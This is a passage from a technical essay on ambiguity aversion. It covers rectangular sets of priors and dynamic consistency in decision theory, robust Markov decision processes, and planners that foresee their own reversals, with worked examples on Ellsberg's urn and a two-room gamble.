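$$\tfrac12(0.2) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.8) = 0.2.$$

Gambling in only one room is worth 0.3, and playing safe in both is still worth 0.4. The agent therefore plans to play safe and does so in whichever room it enters.

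The hull changes the agent's plan but not its behaviour, because pasting adds no new beliefs within either room. The agent still gets 0.4 and misses a plan worth 0.5 under every model it started with.

The hull does help if the agent has to make an earlier decision. Suppose someone offers it a sure 0.45 to stay out of both rooms. If the agent uses the original set and does not foresee its reversal, it expects 0.5 from the rooms, so it refuses the offer and ends up with 0.4. If it uses the hull, it values the rooms at 0.4 and accepts.

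### Possible models and the set used for choosing

Epstein and Schneider explain how an agent can use models it knows to be false. They distinguish the models the agent thinks possible from the set of priors that represents its choices. The second set also reflects how the agent reasons, including any backward induction. An agent can believe that only certain models are possible, derive its next-step beliefs from them, and use the rectangular hull to make decisions.

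Their example is the set of all models within a fixed relative entropy of a reference model. Relative entropy is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The set is not rectangular, but its hull has the same next-step beliefs. They see no intuitive choice that this hull contradicts, though they admit they cannot prove there is none.

The two-room example contains such a choice. The agent can go on believing that $t$ is a single number, but it must choose as though each room had its own value of $t$. This distinction between belief and choice explains how the agent can hold both sets without confusion, but it does not give the agent a reason to turn down a plan that is better under every model it thinks possible.

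### Learning with a rectangular set

A rectangular set does not prevent learning, because next-step beliefs can depend on everything the agent has seen. The agent in the earlier example gives hypothesis H a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and observes signals that are favourable with probability 0.8 under H and 0.2 under L. It gives a favourable first signal a probability between 0.38 and 0.62. For a favourable second signal, the range is 0.58 to 0.74 if the first was favourable and 0.26 to 0.42 if it was unfavourable.

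The hull built from these ranges includes a model that assigns probability 0.38 to a favourable first signal and, if that occurs, 0.74 to a favourable second one. No single prior in the original set produces both numbers, since the first comes from the prior that assigns H the lowest probability and the second from the prior that assigns it the highest. The agent still learns from each signal, but its worst case may use different priors at different steps.

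Epstein and Schneider also describe an agent that never learns. It watches a quantity that rises or falls by 1 at each step, and whatever has happened so far, it puts the probability of a rise between $(1-\kappa)/2$ and $(1+\kappa)/2$, where $\kappa$ measures the ambiguity. In another of their models, a large forecast error widens the range of next-step beliefs, which makes the agent more cautious for a while. The theorem allows all of these patterns, so whoever specifies the next-step beliefs has to decide which one fits the evidence.

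### Adding experts to a panel

Bastianello and colleagues reach the hull by starting instead with a policymaker who consults a panel of experts, each with a single probability distribution. If every expert thinks one policy has the higher expected utility, the policymaker chooses it. If they disagree, the policymaker applies the maxmin rule to their distributions. This procedure can produce reversals, so the policymaker adds experts to the panel until it no longer does.

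The enlarged panel must satisfy three conditions. First, it must agree only on rankings that the original panel agreed on. Second, once an event is known, it must keep every ranking that the original panel would then have agreed on. Third, it must keep the original panel's unanimous rankings of policies whose payoffs depend only on which event occurs. The rectangular hull is the largest panel that satisfies all three. Each new expert takes the event probabilities from one original member and the beliefs conditional on each event from others.

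A smaller enlargement of the set may not remove the reversal. In the urn example, the policymaker could add just one expert, who assigns probability 1/5 to red, 3/10 to blue and 1/2 to green, along with any mixtures of that expert's beliefs with the others'. The three conditions would then hold, but the two larger bets would still be worth 1/2 and 2/3 at the start, so the reversal would remain.

Enlarging the panel can also overturn a unanimous judgment. In another example from Bastianello and colleagues, a new virus may be very deadly, a false alarm or a seasonal flu. The experts agree that it is deadly with probability 1/3, but their probabilities for a false alarm range from 1/90 to 59/90. A lockdown will be popular only if the virus is deadly, and staying open only if it is not. Every expert therefore gives staying open a 2/3 chance of being popular and a lockdown a 1/3 chance.

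The government will soon learn whether the virus is flu. If it is not, a maxmin government will want a lockdown, because the lowest probability that a lockdown will be popular is then about 0.34, against 0.03 for staying open. If the government uses the hull from the start, the lowest probabilities are about 0.12 for a lockdown and 0.04 for staying open, so it chooses a lockdown straight away. The paper treats this as reasonable caution, but the government avoids a later change of mind by overruling every expert it originally consulted.

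### When the added beliefs are harmless

In *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, Lim (2026) asks when the hull makes an agent more cautious without contradicting its original beliefs. In one example, an official must decide whether to approve a policy for a target population after a study of it in another population. The policy's effect in the study population is equally likely to be −2 or 2, and its effect in the target population differs from that by at most 1. Under every prior in the official's set, the average effect in the target population is zero. The study's result indicates the correct sign with probability $p$.

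Before the study, a plan to approve the policy whatever the result has an expected loss of zero under every prior. If the official instead finds the worst case after each result and then averages the two, the expected loss becomes $2p - 1$. Approval then looks worse the more accurate the study is, even though the plan ignores the result. With a perfectly accurate study, the worst average effect is −3 after a bad result and 1 after a good one. These figures come from different priors, and combining them gives an overall average of −1, which no prior in the set gives.

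Lim shows that if all the priors agree on how likely each possible result is, averaging the updated sets gives back the original set exactly when the ambiguity is "partially identified". This means that all the agent's ambiguity concerns differences that no data could reveal, and that it can choose its beliefs about those differences separately in each case. Lim recommends judging by the worst case after seeing the data only when this condition holds, and otherwise prefers the rule that evaluates whole plans in advance.

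The two-room set fails the test. If the gamble pays 1 or nothing, an agent that gambles in both rooms has exactly a one-half chance of winning under every original prior. Across the hull, this chance ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. By Lim's standard, the agent should judge its plan with the original set, which makes gambling the better plan. If each room had its own unrelated value of $t$, the set would pass and playing safe would be the right response.

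### Dependence on the information structure

A set of priors can be rectangular for one tree but not for another. Epstein and Schneider point out that the original Ellsberg set is already rectangular if the agent will first learn whether the ball is red. Every prior gives red a probability of 1/3, and if the ball is not red, the probability of blue can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4. A consistent agent then values "blue or green" at 2/3. If it will first learn whether the ball is green, it needs the hull and values the same bet at 4/9. The two values differ even though the urn is the same and the agent has not yet learned anything about the ball.

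The same problem arises in statistics. A set of models may be rectangular for a tree in which the agent learns the unknown parameter before the data, but real agents see the data first. Lim cites a result by Andrew Ellis which implies that, if every observation is possible under every parameter value, a set can be rectangular for both orders only if the agent has a single prior for the parameter.

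Hill cites the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein among critics who treat this dependence as a weakness. The usual argument for rectangular sets starts from a particular tree and the premise that the agent should be consistent on it. But an agent with Ellsberg's preferences is inconsistent on some trees, and for those trees the argument gives it no reason to have a rectangular set.

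Hill replies that only the tree the agent expects matters. If that is the theorist's tree, consistency requires the agent's set of priors to be rectangular. If a consistent agent's set is not rectangular for the theorist's tree, the agent must expect a different tree, and the theorist should check the model.

An agent that expects other messages can keep Ellsberg's preferences and be consistent on the tree it expects. Translated to the urn, Hill's example has three possible messages: "green", "not green" and no news. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to no news and between 1/12 and 1/6 to "green". With the later beliefs that Hill assigns, "red or green" is worth 7/18 and "blue or green" is worth 19/36, while red is still better than blue.

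When the agent knows its tree, as in the two rooms, this reply does not reduce what the agent gives up to be consistent. It also implies that an agent may have to change its beliefs as soon as it decides to seek information, before any arrives. Hill compares this to buying insurance, which can change the probability of damage. The comparison is weak for the urn, because deciding to ask whether the ball is green does not change what the urn contains.

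### Variational and multiplier preferences

A set of priors divides models sharply into those the agent considers and those it ignores. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2005), in *Dynamic Variational Preferences*, study a more gradual rule that values a plan at

$$V(f) = \min_p \big( \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] + c(p) \big),$$

where the minimum is over all distributions and $c(p)$ is a penalty on distributions the agent finds less plausible. Preferences of this form are called variational. Maxmin expected utility is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set of priors and infinite outside it.

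One can picture an opponent, usually called Nature, who chooses $p$ to hurt the agent and pays $c(p)$ for the choice. Maccheroni and colleagues prove that variational preferences are dynamically consistent exactly when the agent updates by Bayes' rule and Nature cannot save by changing its choice midway. For an agent that will learn which event $G$ has occurred, this "no-gain condition" is

$$c(q) = \beta \sum_G q(G)\, c_G(q_G) \;+ \min_{p:\; p(G) = q(G) \text{ for all } G} c(p),$$

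where $q_G$ is $q$ conditional on $G$ and $c_G$ is the penalty that applies after $G$. On the left, Nature pays for $q$ all at once. On the right, it first pays for the cheapest distribution that gives the events the same probabilities as $q$, and later pays to change the beliefs within the event that occurs. For maxmin expected utility, the condition reduces to rectangularity.

Multiplier preferences, which the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced, satisfy the condition. Their penalty is $\theta$ times the relative entropy between $p$ and a reference model $q$, where $\theta$ is a positive number and a smaller value means more caution. With discounting, $\theta$ must grow by a factor of $1/\beta$ each period. The rule can also be written as

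$$V(f) = -\theta \log \mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-u(f)/\theta}\big].$$

Suppose the two-room gamble pays 1 or nothing and the reference model gives it even odds in each room. If $\theta = 1$, gambling in both rooms is worth about 0.38 before the toss, and the gamble is worth the same once the agent is in either room, so the agent always plays safe. If $\theta = 2$, the value is about 0.44 at both times, so the agent always gambles. The agent doesn't reverse its plan in either case, because the value doesn't change after the toss.

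An agent that follows the second formula has this consistency but cannot have both of Ellsberg's preferences, because the formula ranks plans exactly as an expected-utility agent would if it had the single prior $q$ and a more cautious utility function.

Other penalties can fail the no-gain condition. Maccheroni and colleagues show that mean-variance preferences, which subtract a multiple of the variance from the average payoff, are not dynamically consistent. Before the coin toss, the variance includes the difference between the two rooms' average payoffs, which no longer counts once the agent is in a room.

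Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that an agent that receives payoffs over many periods has few alternatives. If it evaluates plans one step at a time and satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion and a standard monotonicity axiom, its preferences must be variational. Adding the same sure amount of utility to an ambiguous option and a sure one then never changes which of them it chooses. Experiments suggest that people become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off, but such an agent cannot. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca find no such general restriction for problems with only a final payoff, like the two rooms.

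### Why alpha-maxmin is inconsistent

The alpha-maxmin rule gives weight $\alpha$ to a plan's worst expected utility and weight $1 - \alpha$ to its best. It suits an agent that is neither fully pessimistic nor fully optimistic, but it can produce reversals even when the set of priors is rectangular.

Take the hull of the Ellsberg set and let $\alpha = 1/2$. The agent receives nothing if the ball is green. If it is not green, the agent can take a sure 0.55 or bet on red, which pays 1 if it wins. At the start, the two plans have these values:

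| Plan | Worst case | Best case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red if not green | 0.200 | 0.556 | 0.378 |
| Take 0.55 if not green | 0.275 | 0.458 | 0.367 |

The agent plans to bet on red. After it learns "not green", the bet's worst case is 0.4 and its best case is about 0.667, so the agent values it at about 0.533 and takes the sure 0.55 instead.

The reversal occurs because the best case at the start combines a high chance of red with a 5/6 chance of reaching the choice, while the worst case combines a low chance of red with a 1/2 chance of reaching it. The bet's good outcomes therefore count for more at the start than once the agent reaches the choice. A pure maxmin agent uses the same 1/2 chance for both plans, so the reversal does not occur.

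Beißner, Lin and Riedel construct a recursive version of the rule in *Dynamically Consistent α-Maxmin Expected Utility* (2017). In this example, an agent that applies the weighting separately at each step initially values the bet at about 0.356 and the sure option at 0.367, so it plans to take the 0.55 and later does. However, it no longer values a whole plan by averaging that plan's overall best and worst cases.

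## Rectangularity in robust Markov decision processes

An agent with a rectangular set can find its best plan by working backwards through the tree, but the tree grows quickly. With two situations and two actions in each, more than two million histories are possible after ten steps. Engineers and AI researchers avoid this growth by planning over situations instead of histories. When they extended this method to worst-case planning, they came to rely on rectangular sets too, because the method can give wrong answers without them.

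### The robust Bellman equation

A Markov decision process is a sequential decision problem with a set of states and a set of actions. In state $s$ the agent takes an action $a$, moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$ and collects a reward $r(s,a,s')$. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy specifies what the agent does after every history, and a policy is stationary if this depends only on the current state. The return of a policy is its expected total reward, with rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma < 1$ per step.

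If the agent knows $P$, the best achievable value $v(s)$ from each state satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$v(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big].$$

Each state has one equation, however many histories lead to it. A stationary policy that takes the maximising action in every state is optimal from every starting state.

In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities $P$ belong to some set $\mathcal{P}$, and it seeks the policy with the highest worst-case return. The set is often built from data. If it has a 95% chance of containing the true probabilities, the agent has at least a 95% chance of doing at least as well as its calculated worst case. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the problem to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, and the model most people now use to two papers from 2005,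 one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

The 2005 papers assume that the set is $(s,a)$-rectangular. This means that $\mathcal{P}$ consists of a separate set $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ for each state and action, and contains every way of picking one distribution from each. Nature, the imagined opponent who picks the worst model, can then choose the probabilities for one state and action without restricting its choice for any other. The best worst-case values satisfy the robust Bellman equation,

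$$v(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big].$$

Robust value iteration solves this equation by starting with any guess for $v$, putting it into the right-hand side to get a new $v$, and repeating. For example, suppose a machine is either working or broken, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Its owner knows the following:

| State and action | Reward | Probability that the machine works next |
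|---|---|---|
| Working, run at full speed | 2 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Working, run at half speed | 1.5 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Broken, repair | 0 | 0.2 to 0.5 |

Starting from a guess of zero for both states, the first round counts only immediate rewards. It gives a working machine a value of 2 and a broken one a value of 0. In the next round, a working machine is worth more than a broken one, so the worst case is the lowest probability in each row:

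$$\begin{aligned}
\text{full speed:}\quad & 2 + 0.9\,(0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 0) = 3.08\\
\text{half speed:}\quad & 1.5 + 0.9\,(0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 0) = 3.12\\
\text{repair:}\quad & 0 + 0.9\,(0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 0) = 0.36
\end{aligned}$$

The new values are 3.12 and 0.36, and the owner now prefers half speed. Each round shrinks the largest remaining error by at least a tenth. The values settle at about 11.35 and 7.30, and half speed is still the better choice.

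The calculation takes a separate minimum in each row, which is correct only if the lowest probabilities can all hold at once. If machines that broke down often were always easy to repair, those probabilities could not all hold together, and the calculated values would be too low.

### Sets that link the actions in a state

A weaker condition, $s$-rectangularity, lets Nature choose separately for each state but may link the actions within a state. The set then consists of a separate set $\mathcal{P}_s$ for each state, and each member of $\mathcal{P}_s$ gives the transition probabilities for all the actions there. If the set is also convex and closed, there is still a robust Bellman equation:

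$$v(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{P_s \in \mathcal{P}_s} \sum_a \pi(a) \sum_{s'} P_s(a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big],$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$. Nature now has to choose one $P_s$ for the whole mixture of actions, so the agent may do better by choosing at random.

To see why, suppose both gambles from the two-room example are in one room. One wins with probability $t$ and the other with probability $1-t$, where $t$ is between 0.2 and 0.8, and the safe option still pays 0.4. Either gamble alone has a worst case of 0.2. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, it wins half the time whatever $t$ is, because each gamble hedges the other. If the set were $(s,a)$-rectangular, Nature could give both gambles a winning probability of 0.2, so tossing the coin would not help and the agent would choose the safe option.

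The best probabilities for mixing actions are not always simple. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and two actions in which the best policy takes one action with probability $\sqrt3 - 1$, or about 0.73. This policy guarantees a return of about 0.85, while a policy that always takes the same action guarantees nothing. Random choices can also be hard to defend, for example to doctors using a policy to select treatments.

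### One model for the whole run, or a new one at each step

*Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) compares two versions of the problem. In the static version, Nature picks one model before the agent starts and keeps it for the whole run. In the game version, Nature and the agent choose simultaneously at every state the agent reaches, and Nature may pick a different model each time. Li and Shapiro show that the two versions are equivalent under a condition that all the mainstream rectangular sets satisfy.

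The versions agree because Nature gains nothing by changing its choice. Against a stationary policy, Nature faces a Markov decision process with the same states, where its actions in state $s$ are the members of $\mathcal{P}_s$ and its goal is to minimise the agent's return. Like any Markov decision process, this one has a stationary solution, so Nature can minimise the return by making the same choice on every visit to a state. If the set is rectangular, it contains a single model that combines all these choices, and Nature could have picked that model at the start.

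In the original two-room example, the versions match Grünwald and Halpern's two games against a bookie. The agent can guarantee 0.5 if Nature fixes $t$ before the coin toss, but only 0.4 if Nature chooses $t$ after seeing the room.

The agent loses here because Nature sees the room before choosing $t$. If the agent plays repeatedly, with a new coin toss each time, and Nature has to choose a new $t$ before each toss, gambling in both rooms is still worth 0.5 every time.

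Grand-Clément analyses this timing in general. If Nature chooses after seeing the state and the action, it has the same power as if the set were replaced by the smallest $(s,a)$-rectangular set containing the original set. If Nature sees the state but not the action, the replacement is the smallest $s$-rectangular set containing the original set. These extensions correspond to the economists' rectangular hull.

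Nature may be able to predict the state even if it has to choose before seeing it. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One model always sends it to the first of two states, and another always sends it to the second. The agent earns something if Nature keeps to either model or to any fixed mixture of them, but it earns nothing if Nature alternates between the models, because it then moves at every step.

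### What the agent can no longer learn

If Nature can choose again at every visit, the agent cannot use past observations to predict what will happen next. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a good state that gives a reward of 1, and the other leads to a bad state that gives none. Both states lead back to the start, and the agent does not know which action is which. If the actions' effects never change, the agent can try one at random and choose correctly from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this guarantees a return of about 4.29. If Nature can swap the actions at each visit, the agent can do no better than choosing at random every time, which gives a return of about 2.37.

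The set in this example is $s$-rectangular but contains only two models. If it also contained every mixture of them, the guarantee would fall to 2.37, even if Nature could never change its choice. Under the even mixture, each action leads to the good state half the time, so the agent can learn nothing useful. This is why a stationary policy can be optimal for a convex rectangular set. Learning cannot raise the worst-case return, although it could still help the agent a lot if the true model were one of the original two.

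Rectangularity also stops the agent from applying what it learns in one state to another. Suppose the agent plays in the two rooms repeatedly, and $t$ is permanently either 0.2 or 0.8. Without rectangularity, the agent can work out $t$ by gambling in room A for a while, and then it also knows whether to gamble in room B. In the long run, it gambles in the favourable room and plays safe in the other, for an average of 0.6.

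With the rectangular hull of this set, the agent learns nothing about room B from its results in room A. The gamble could be bad in both rooms, in which case the agent's best long-run average is 0.4. If Nature can also choose again on every visit, the agent's results in room A don't even tell it what to expect on its next visit there.

### Why only rectangular sets work in general

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study policy evaluation, the problem of finding the worst-case return of a given stationary policy. They prove that $s$-rectangular and $(s,a)$-rectangular uncertainty sets are the only ones for which a Bellman equation solves this problem for all rewards. Researchers had long treated rectangularity as a convenient assumption and looked for weaker ones that would keep the Bellman equation, but this result rules those out unless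 the rewards are restricted.

The 2026 introduction gives a corresponding result for finding the best policy. If Nature can choose from a closed set of models and their mixtures, the robust Bellman equation gives the correct value for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions exactly when this enlarged set is $s$-rectangular.

The proof uses a property that Grand-Clément and colleagues call simultaneous solvability. Suppose that each state has its own table of payoffs. A set of models has the property if, for every choice of tables, one model in the set minimises the total payoff in every state at once. The Bellman equation takes a separate minimum in each state, so it is correct only if a single model can achieve all those minimums. If a set has this property, the set together with its mixtures must contain every combination of its members' choices for separate states, which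 makes this larger set $s$-rectangular.

The two-room set fails this test because no single $t$ is worst in both rooms, so the equation gives the rooms too low a value, as the hull does.

Another theorem in Grand-Clément's introduction, which he credits to a different 2026 paper, concerns uniformly optimal policies, which are optimal for every starting state, fixed or random. If the uncertainty set is closed and convex and there are at least two states and two actions, such a policy exists for all rewards and discount factors only if the set is $s$-rectangular. This is true even if policies can depend on the agent's whole history. If the policy must also be deterministic, the set has to be $(s,a)$-rectangular.

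This theorem resembles the economists' result about dynamic consistency. The agent in the two rooms reverses its plan because no policy is optimal for all three of its possible starting points: room A, room B and a coin toss between them.

Both theorems require a set to work for every possible reward, so a non-rectangular set may cause no trouble in a particular problem, as when the gamble is worth $t$ in both rooms.

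### How hard non-rectangular problems are

Without the Bellman equation, even evaluating one fixed policy can be very hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that compares the task to planning a tour of $n$ towns. A traveller starts in one town and earns 1 for every step spent there. Nature chooses the probability of taking each road. The probabilities for the roads out of each town must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities for the roads into it.

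Nature tries to keep the traveller away from the starting town, but the rule about entering means that the traveller gets back within $n$ steps on average. The traveller's total discounted reward is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. It equals this bound only if the traveller always comes back after exactly $n$ steps, which requires a route that visits every town once and ends where it began.

Deciding whether a road network has such a route is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Computing worst-case returns must be at least as hard. The rule about entering towns causes the difficulty because it links the probabilities for different states. Without that rule, the set would be $(s,a)$-rectangular and value iteration would solve the problem.

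Finding the policy with the best worst case is NP-hard in general, even when the set contains only two models. Evaluating a given policy is usually easy with so few models.

Factor models are a partial exception. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), subtitled *Beyond Rectangularity*, studies sets in which every transition distribution is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, called factors:

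$$P(s,a,\cdot) = \sum_i u_{sa}(i)\, w^i.$$

The weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are fixed, and Nature chooses each factor $w^i$ from its own set. The same factor can appear in many states, so the overall uncertainty set need not be rectangular. The paper still proves that some stationary deterministic policy is optimal.

That result requires rewards that do not depend on the next state. Nature then minimizes the return by making every factor lead to low-value states, so the same choice of factors is worst wherever the agent starts. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that the worst-case return then equals that of the smallest $(s,a)$-rectangular set containing the model. They argue that this undermines the case for factor models, which researchers had proposed as a less pessimistic alternative to rectangular sets.

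The two-room example does not satisfy the condition on rewards. Suppose a gamble in either room sends the agent to room A with probability $t$ and to room B otherwise, and pays 1 if the agent stays in the same room. The gamble then has an expected payoff of $t$ in room A and $1-t$ in room B, as before. This is a factor model with one unknown factor, but its rewards depend on the next state, so lowering $t$ reduces the expected payoff in room A and increases it in room B. Grand-Clément used ChatGPT to find a proof that evaluating a policy with rewards of this kind is NP-hard, even with a single factor.

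Another way to limit pessimism is to give Nature a single budget for the whole model. Nature can choose any transition probabilities whose total distance from a reference model, measured by some norm, is below a limit. It can then make one state much worse or many states slightly worse, but it cannot make every state as bad as possible.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that non-rectangular problems with norm-bounded sets of models are much easier than the hardness proofs suggest. One such proof needs a very large set of models, whereas a norm-bounded set has one overall constraint and usually a small radius. The paper compares evaluating a policy to packing a knapsack with a small budget, which is much easier than solving a problem with many linked constraints. This argument about difficulty is informal, and it does not restore the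 Bellman equation.

### Where computation and consistency part ways

Engineers adopted rectangularity mainly because it makes worst-case planning practical. Li and Shapiro describe it as a condition that earlier researchers identified to obtain equations they could solve step by step. Epstein and Schneider wanted an agent that would keep to its plans. Using a set that is rectangular in their sense achieves both aims, but if a set is only easy to compute with, the agent may still be inconsistent.

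With a norm-bounded set, an agent can abandon its plan even though the worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose the gamble wins with probability $a$ in room A and $b$ in room B, and the distances of $a$ and $b$ from one half add up to at most 0.15. Gambling in both rooms is worth at least $0.5 - 0.15/2 = 0.425$, so the agent plans to gamble rather than take the safe 0.4. But in room A, it has to allow for $a = 0.35$, so it prefers to play safe.

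This reversal matters for a machine that works out its best action again in each new state, which will end up with 0.4 instead of the guaranteed 0.425. A machine that computes a policy once and then follows it will get the full 0.425.

An $s$-rectangular set can cause a similar reversal even though it has a Bellman equation. In the single room with both gambles, the agent's best policy is to choose between them by tossing a coin. If the coin selects the first gamble and the agent reconsiders before acting, that gamble now has a worst case of 0.2, so the agent would rather play safe. The Bellman equation does not capture this reversal because it values the random choice before the toss and does not treat the result as a new state. An $(s,a)$-rectangular set avoids the problem because the agent never needs to choose at random.

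The two approaches also differ in what they let the agent learn. Epstein and Schneider apply rectangularity to a tree of histories, so the agent's range of next-step beliefs can narrow as evidence comes in. Engineers usually attach the range to a state, and it stays the same however many times the agent visits that state.

An engineer can restore some of this memory by adding it to the state. In a model called "lightning does not strike twice", Nature may depart from a reference model at most $k$ times, and the agent can see each departure. Grand-Clément shows that the agent can plan optimally by tracking its current state and the number of departures so far. The enlarged problem has a Bellman equation, but also $k+1$ copies of every original state. A fuller record of what the agent has seen would add many more states, and a complete record would turn the state space back into the tree of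 histories.

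## Planners that foresee their own reversals

Rectangular sets keep an agent consistent by changing the set of priors it acts on. An agent can instead keep its original set, update each prior separately, and accept that it will sometimes abandon the plan it would most like to follow. How much it loses by doing so depends on whether it predicts these reversals. A naive planner picks the plan that looks best at each point and assumes it will carry that plan out. A sophisticated planner predicts its own later choices and picks the best plan among those it will carry out.

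### How a naive planner loses for certain

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, show that naivety can leave an agent worse off whatever happens. They use a larger version of Ellsberg's urn. In the colours used earlier, a third of the balls are red and the rest are blue or green in any proportion. The agent can bet on "red or green" for free and win 10 if it is right, or it can pay a small fee, say 1, for a two-stage bet. In the two-stage bet, someone draws a ball and announces whether it is green. If it is, the agent wins 10. Otherwise, the agent chooses to bet on red or on blue, again for 10.

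Paying the fee and planning to bet on blue amounts to a bet on "blue or green", which has a worst case of about 6.67, or 5.67 after the fee. The free bet has a worst case of 3.33, so the agent pays. If it then hears that the ball is not green, the probability of red is at least 1/3 and the probability of blue could be zero, so it bets on red instead.

| | Red ball | Blue ball | Green ball |
|---|---|---|---|
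| Free bet on red or green | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| What the agent plans: pay, then bet on blue | −1 | 9 | 9 |
| What the agent does: pay, then bet on red | 9 | −1 | 9 |

Whichever ball comes out, the agent has 1 less than the free bet would have given it. In decision theory, this means that the free bet dominates the agent's behaviour. Neither bad luck nor a poor choice of priors explains the loss, since no prior makes the agent's behaviour better than the free bet. Any fee below 3.33 gives the same result.

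The agent that refused a sure 0.45 to stay out of the two rooms, and ended up with 0.4, fell into the same trap.

Siniscalchi defends ambiguity aversion against most of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objections but accepts this one. Siniscalchi argues that rational preferences must at least be transitive and never lead to dominated choices, so naivety is a form of bounded rationality.

### Planning around later choices

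Strotz's remedy for impatient planners also works here. The agent should choose "the best plan among those [s]he will actually follow". It finds this plan by backward induction:

1. The agent starts with the last decisions in the tree. For each one, it works out what its updated set of priors will be and which action will then have the best worst case.
2. It discards every plan that prescribes a different action at any of those points.
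3. It moves back one decision, compares the remaining plans using the set of priors it will have there, and again discards those it would not follow.
4. When it reaches the start, it compares the surviving plans using its original set.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe this kind of planning as a game between the agent's earlier and later selves, in which each self has its own preferences and the earlier one moves first.

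In the two-room example, the agent predicts that it will play safe in both room A and room B, which rules out every other plan. Playing safe in both is worth 0.4, so the agent accepts 0.45 to stay out. In the urn example, it predicts that it will bet on red if it pays the fee, so it takes the free bet instead.

So far the sophisticated planner behaves just like an agent that uses the rectangular hull. The two differ if the safe option pays only 0.15. The gamble's worst case in either room is 0.2, so an agent with the original set will gamble on arrival, as planned. An agent that uses the hull values the rooms at 0.2 and takes the 0.45. The sophisticated planner values them at 0.5 and turns down the 0.45, because it gives up a good plan only when it would later abandon it.

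This makes planning harder. With the safe option at 0.15, each room is worth 0.2 to the agent once it arrives, but the pair is worth 0.5 before the toss, so the planner can't summarise each situation by a single value the way the robust Bellman equation does. It has to track the rewards its later choices will bring in every state and re-evaluate those choices from each earlier point.

### Paying to be bound or to stay ignorant

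When the safe option is worth 0.4 again, the sophisticated planner gets 0.4 from the rooms but still values gambling in both at 0.5. It would therefore give up as much as 0.1 to commit to gambling in both, for example by having someone lock the safe option away before the toss.

The agent would give up the same amount to choose without learning which room it is in. If it can't tell the rooms apart, it must either gamble in both or play safe in both, and it values these options at 0.5 and 0.4, as it did before the toss.

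How much the agent would give up for a lock depends on what the safe option yields. If the safe option yields 0.21, the agent will take it in either room and would give up as much as 0.29 for a lock that prevents this. If it yields 0.19, the agent will gamble anyway and has no use for a lock, so the slightly worse safe option leaves it much better off.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein find the same behaviour in the urn. Suppose the agent can choose between "red or green" and "blue or green" either before or after it hears whether the ball is green, at no charge. If it chooses before, it takes "blue or green", which has a worst case of 6.67, but if it waits, it will end up with "red or green", which has a worst case of 3.33. It therefore refuses to hear the news and would pay to avoid it.

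They consider this irrational and conclude that Ellsberg's preferences are too. Their argument has five steps, the first of which they leave implicit:

1. Free information cannot hurt a rational agent, because the agent can always ignore it.
2. A choice is rational only if the agent would not regret it after someone explained the decision to it without adding any new facts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein take this test from Gilboa and Schmeidler.
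3. The only benefit of refusing the news is that it stops the agent from making a choice it would later want to make.
4. Binding oneself makes sense when it changes what an opponent will do, or when it guards against an urge such as addiction that no amount of thought will remove. Here there is no opponent and no urge. The agent's set of priors is a mental construct it uses to think about uncertainty, and it is free to change it.
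5. An agent that understood all this would change how it models its situation instead of paying to stay ignorant.

They add that theorists introduced ambiguity to represent a lack of reliable information, so one would expect an agent facing ambiguity to value information more, if anything. They suggest that a statistician who chose to ignore some of the available data should feel embarrassed.

The last step does not establish what the agent should change. The agent could keep Ellsberg's preferences and update in a way that keeps it following its plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein also reject this, partly because such an agent may respond to sunk costs.

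### Information against commitment

Siniscalchi's main reply is that this agent cannot ignore what it hears. To ignore the news, it would have to bet on blue after learning that the ball is not green, but it knows it will bet on red. Hearing the news gives the agent more information and also means that it will choose according to its updated preferences, so a refusal to hear the news could be a response to either effect.

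Siniscalchi compares this to an agent that prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a sure 2. The choice does not show that the agent likes risk, because the gamble also has a higher average payoff. Testing its attitude to risk would require options with the same average payoff, and testing its attitude to information would likewise require letting it commit to a plan both with and without the information.

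An agent that can commit to a plan is never worse off for learning more, because it can still choose any plan that was available without the information, as well as plans that depend on what it learns. In the two-room example, a committed agent that will see the room has four plans, and one that won't has two of those four. The best plan has a value of 0.5 in both cases, so the information adds nothing. The ability to commit adds 0.1, and an agent that gives up value to stay ignorant is using ignorance as a substitute for commitment.

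Siniscalchi points out that the urn example is a weak test for the same reason. Even an agent that can commit has no use for the news, so only the loss of commitment could affect the choice. In a modified version, the news is useful. The agent chooses between a bet on "red or green" and a bet on blue alone, either before or after hearing whether the ball is green.

| Situation | What the agent does | Worst case |
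|---|---|---|
| No news | Bets on "red or green" | 3.33 |
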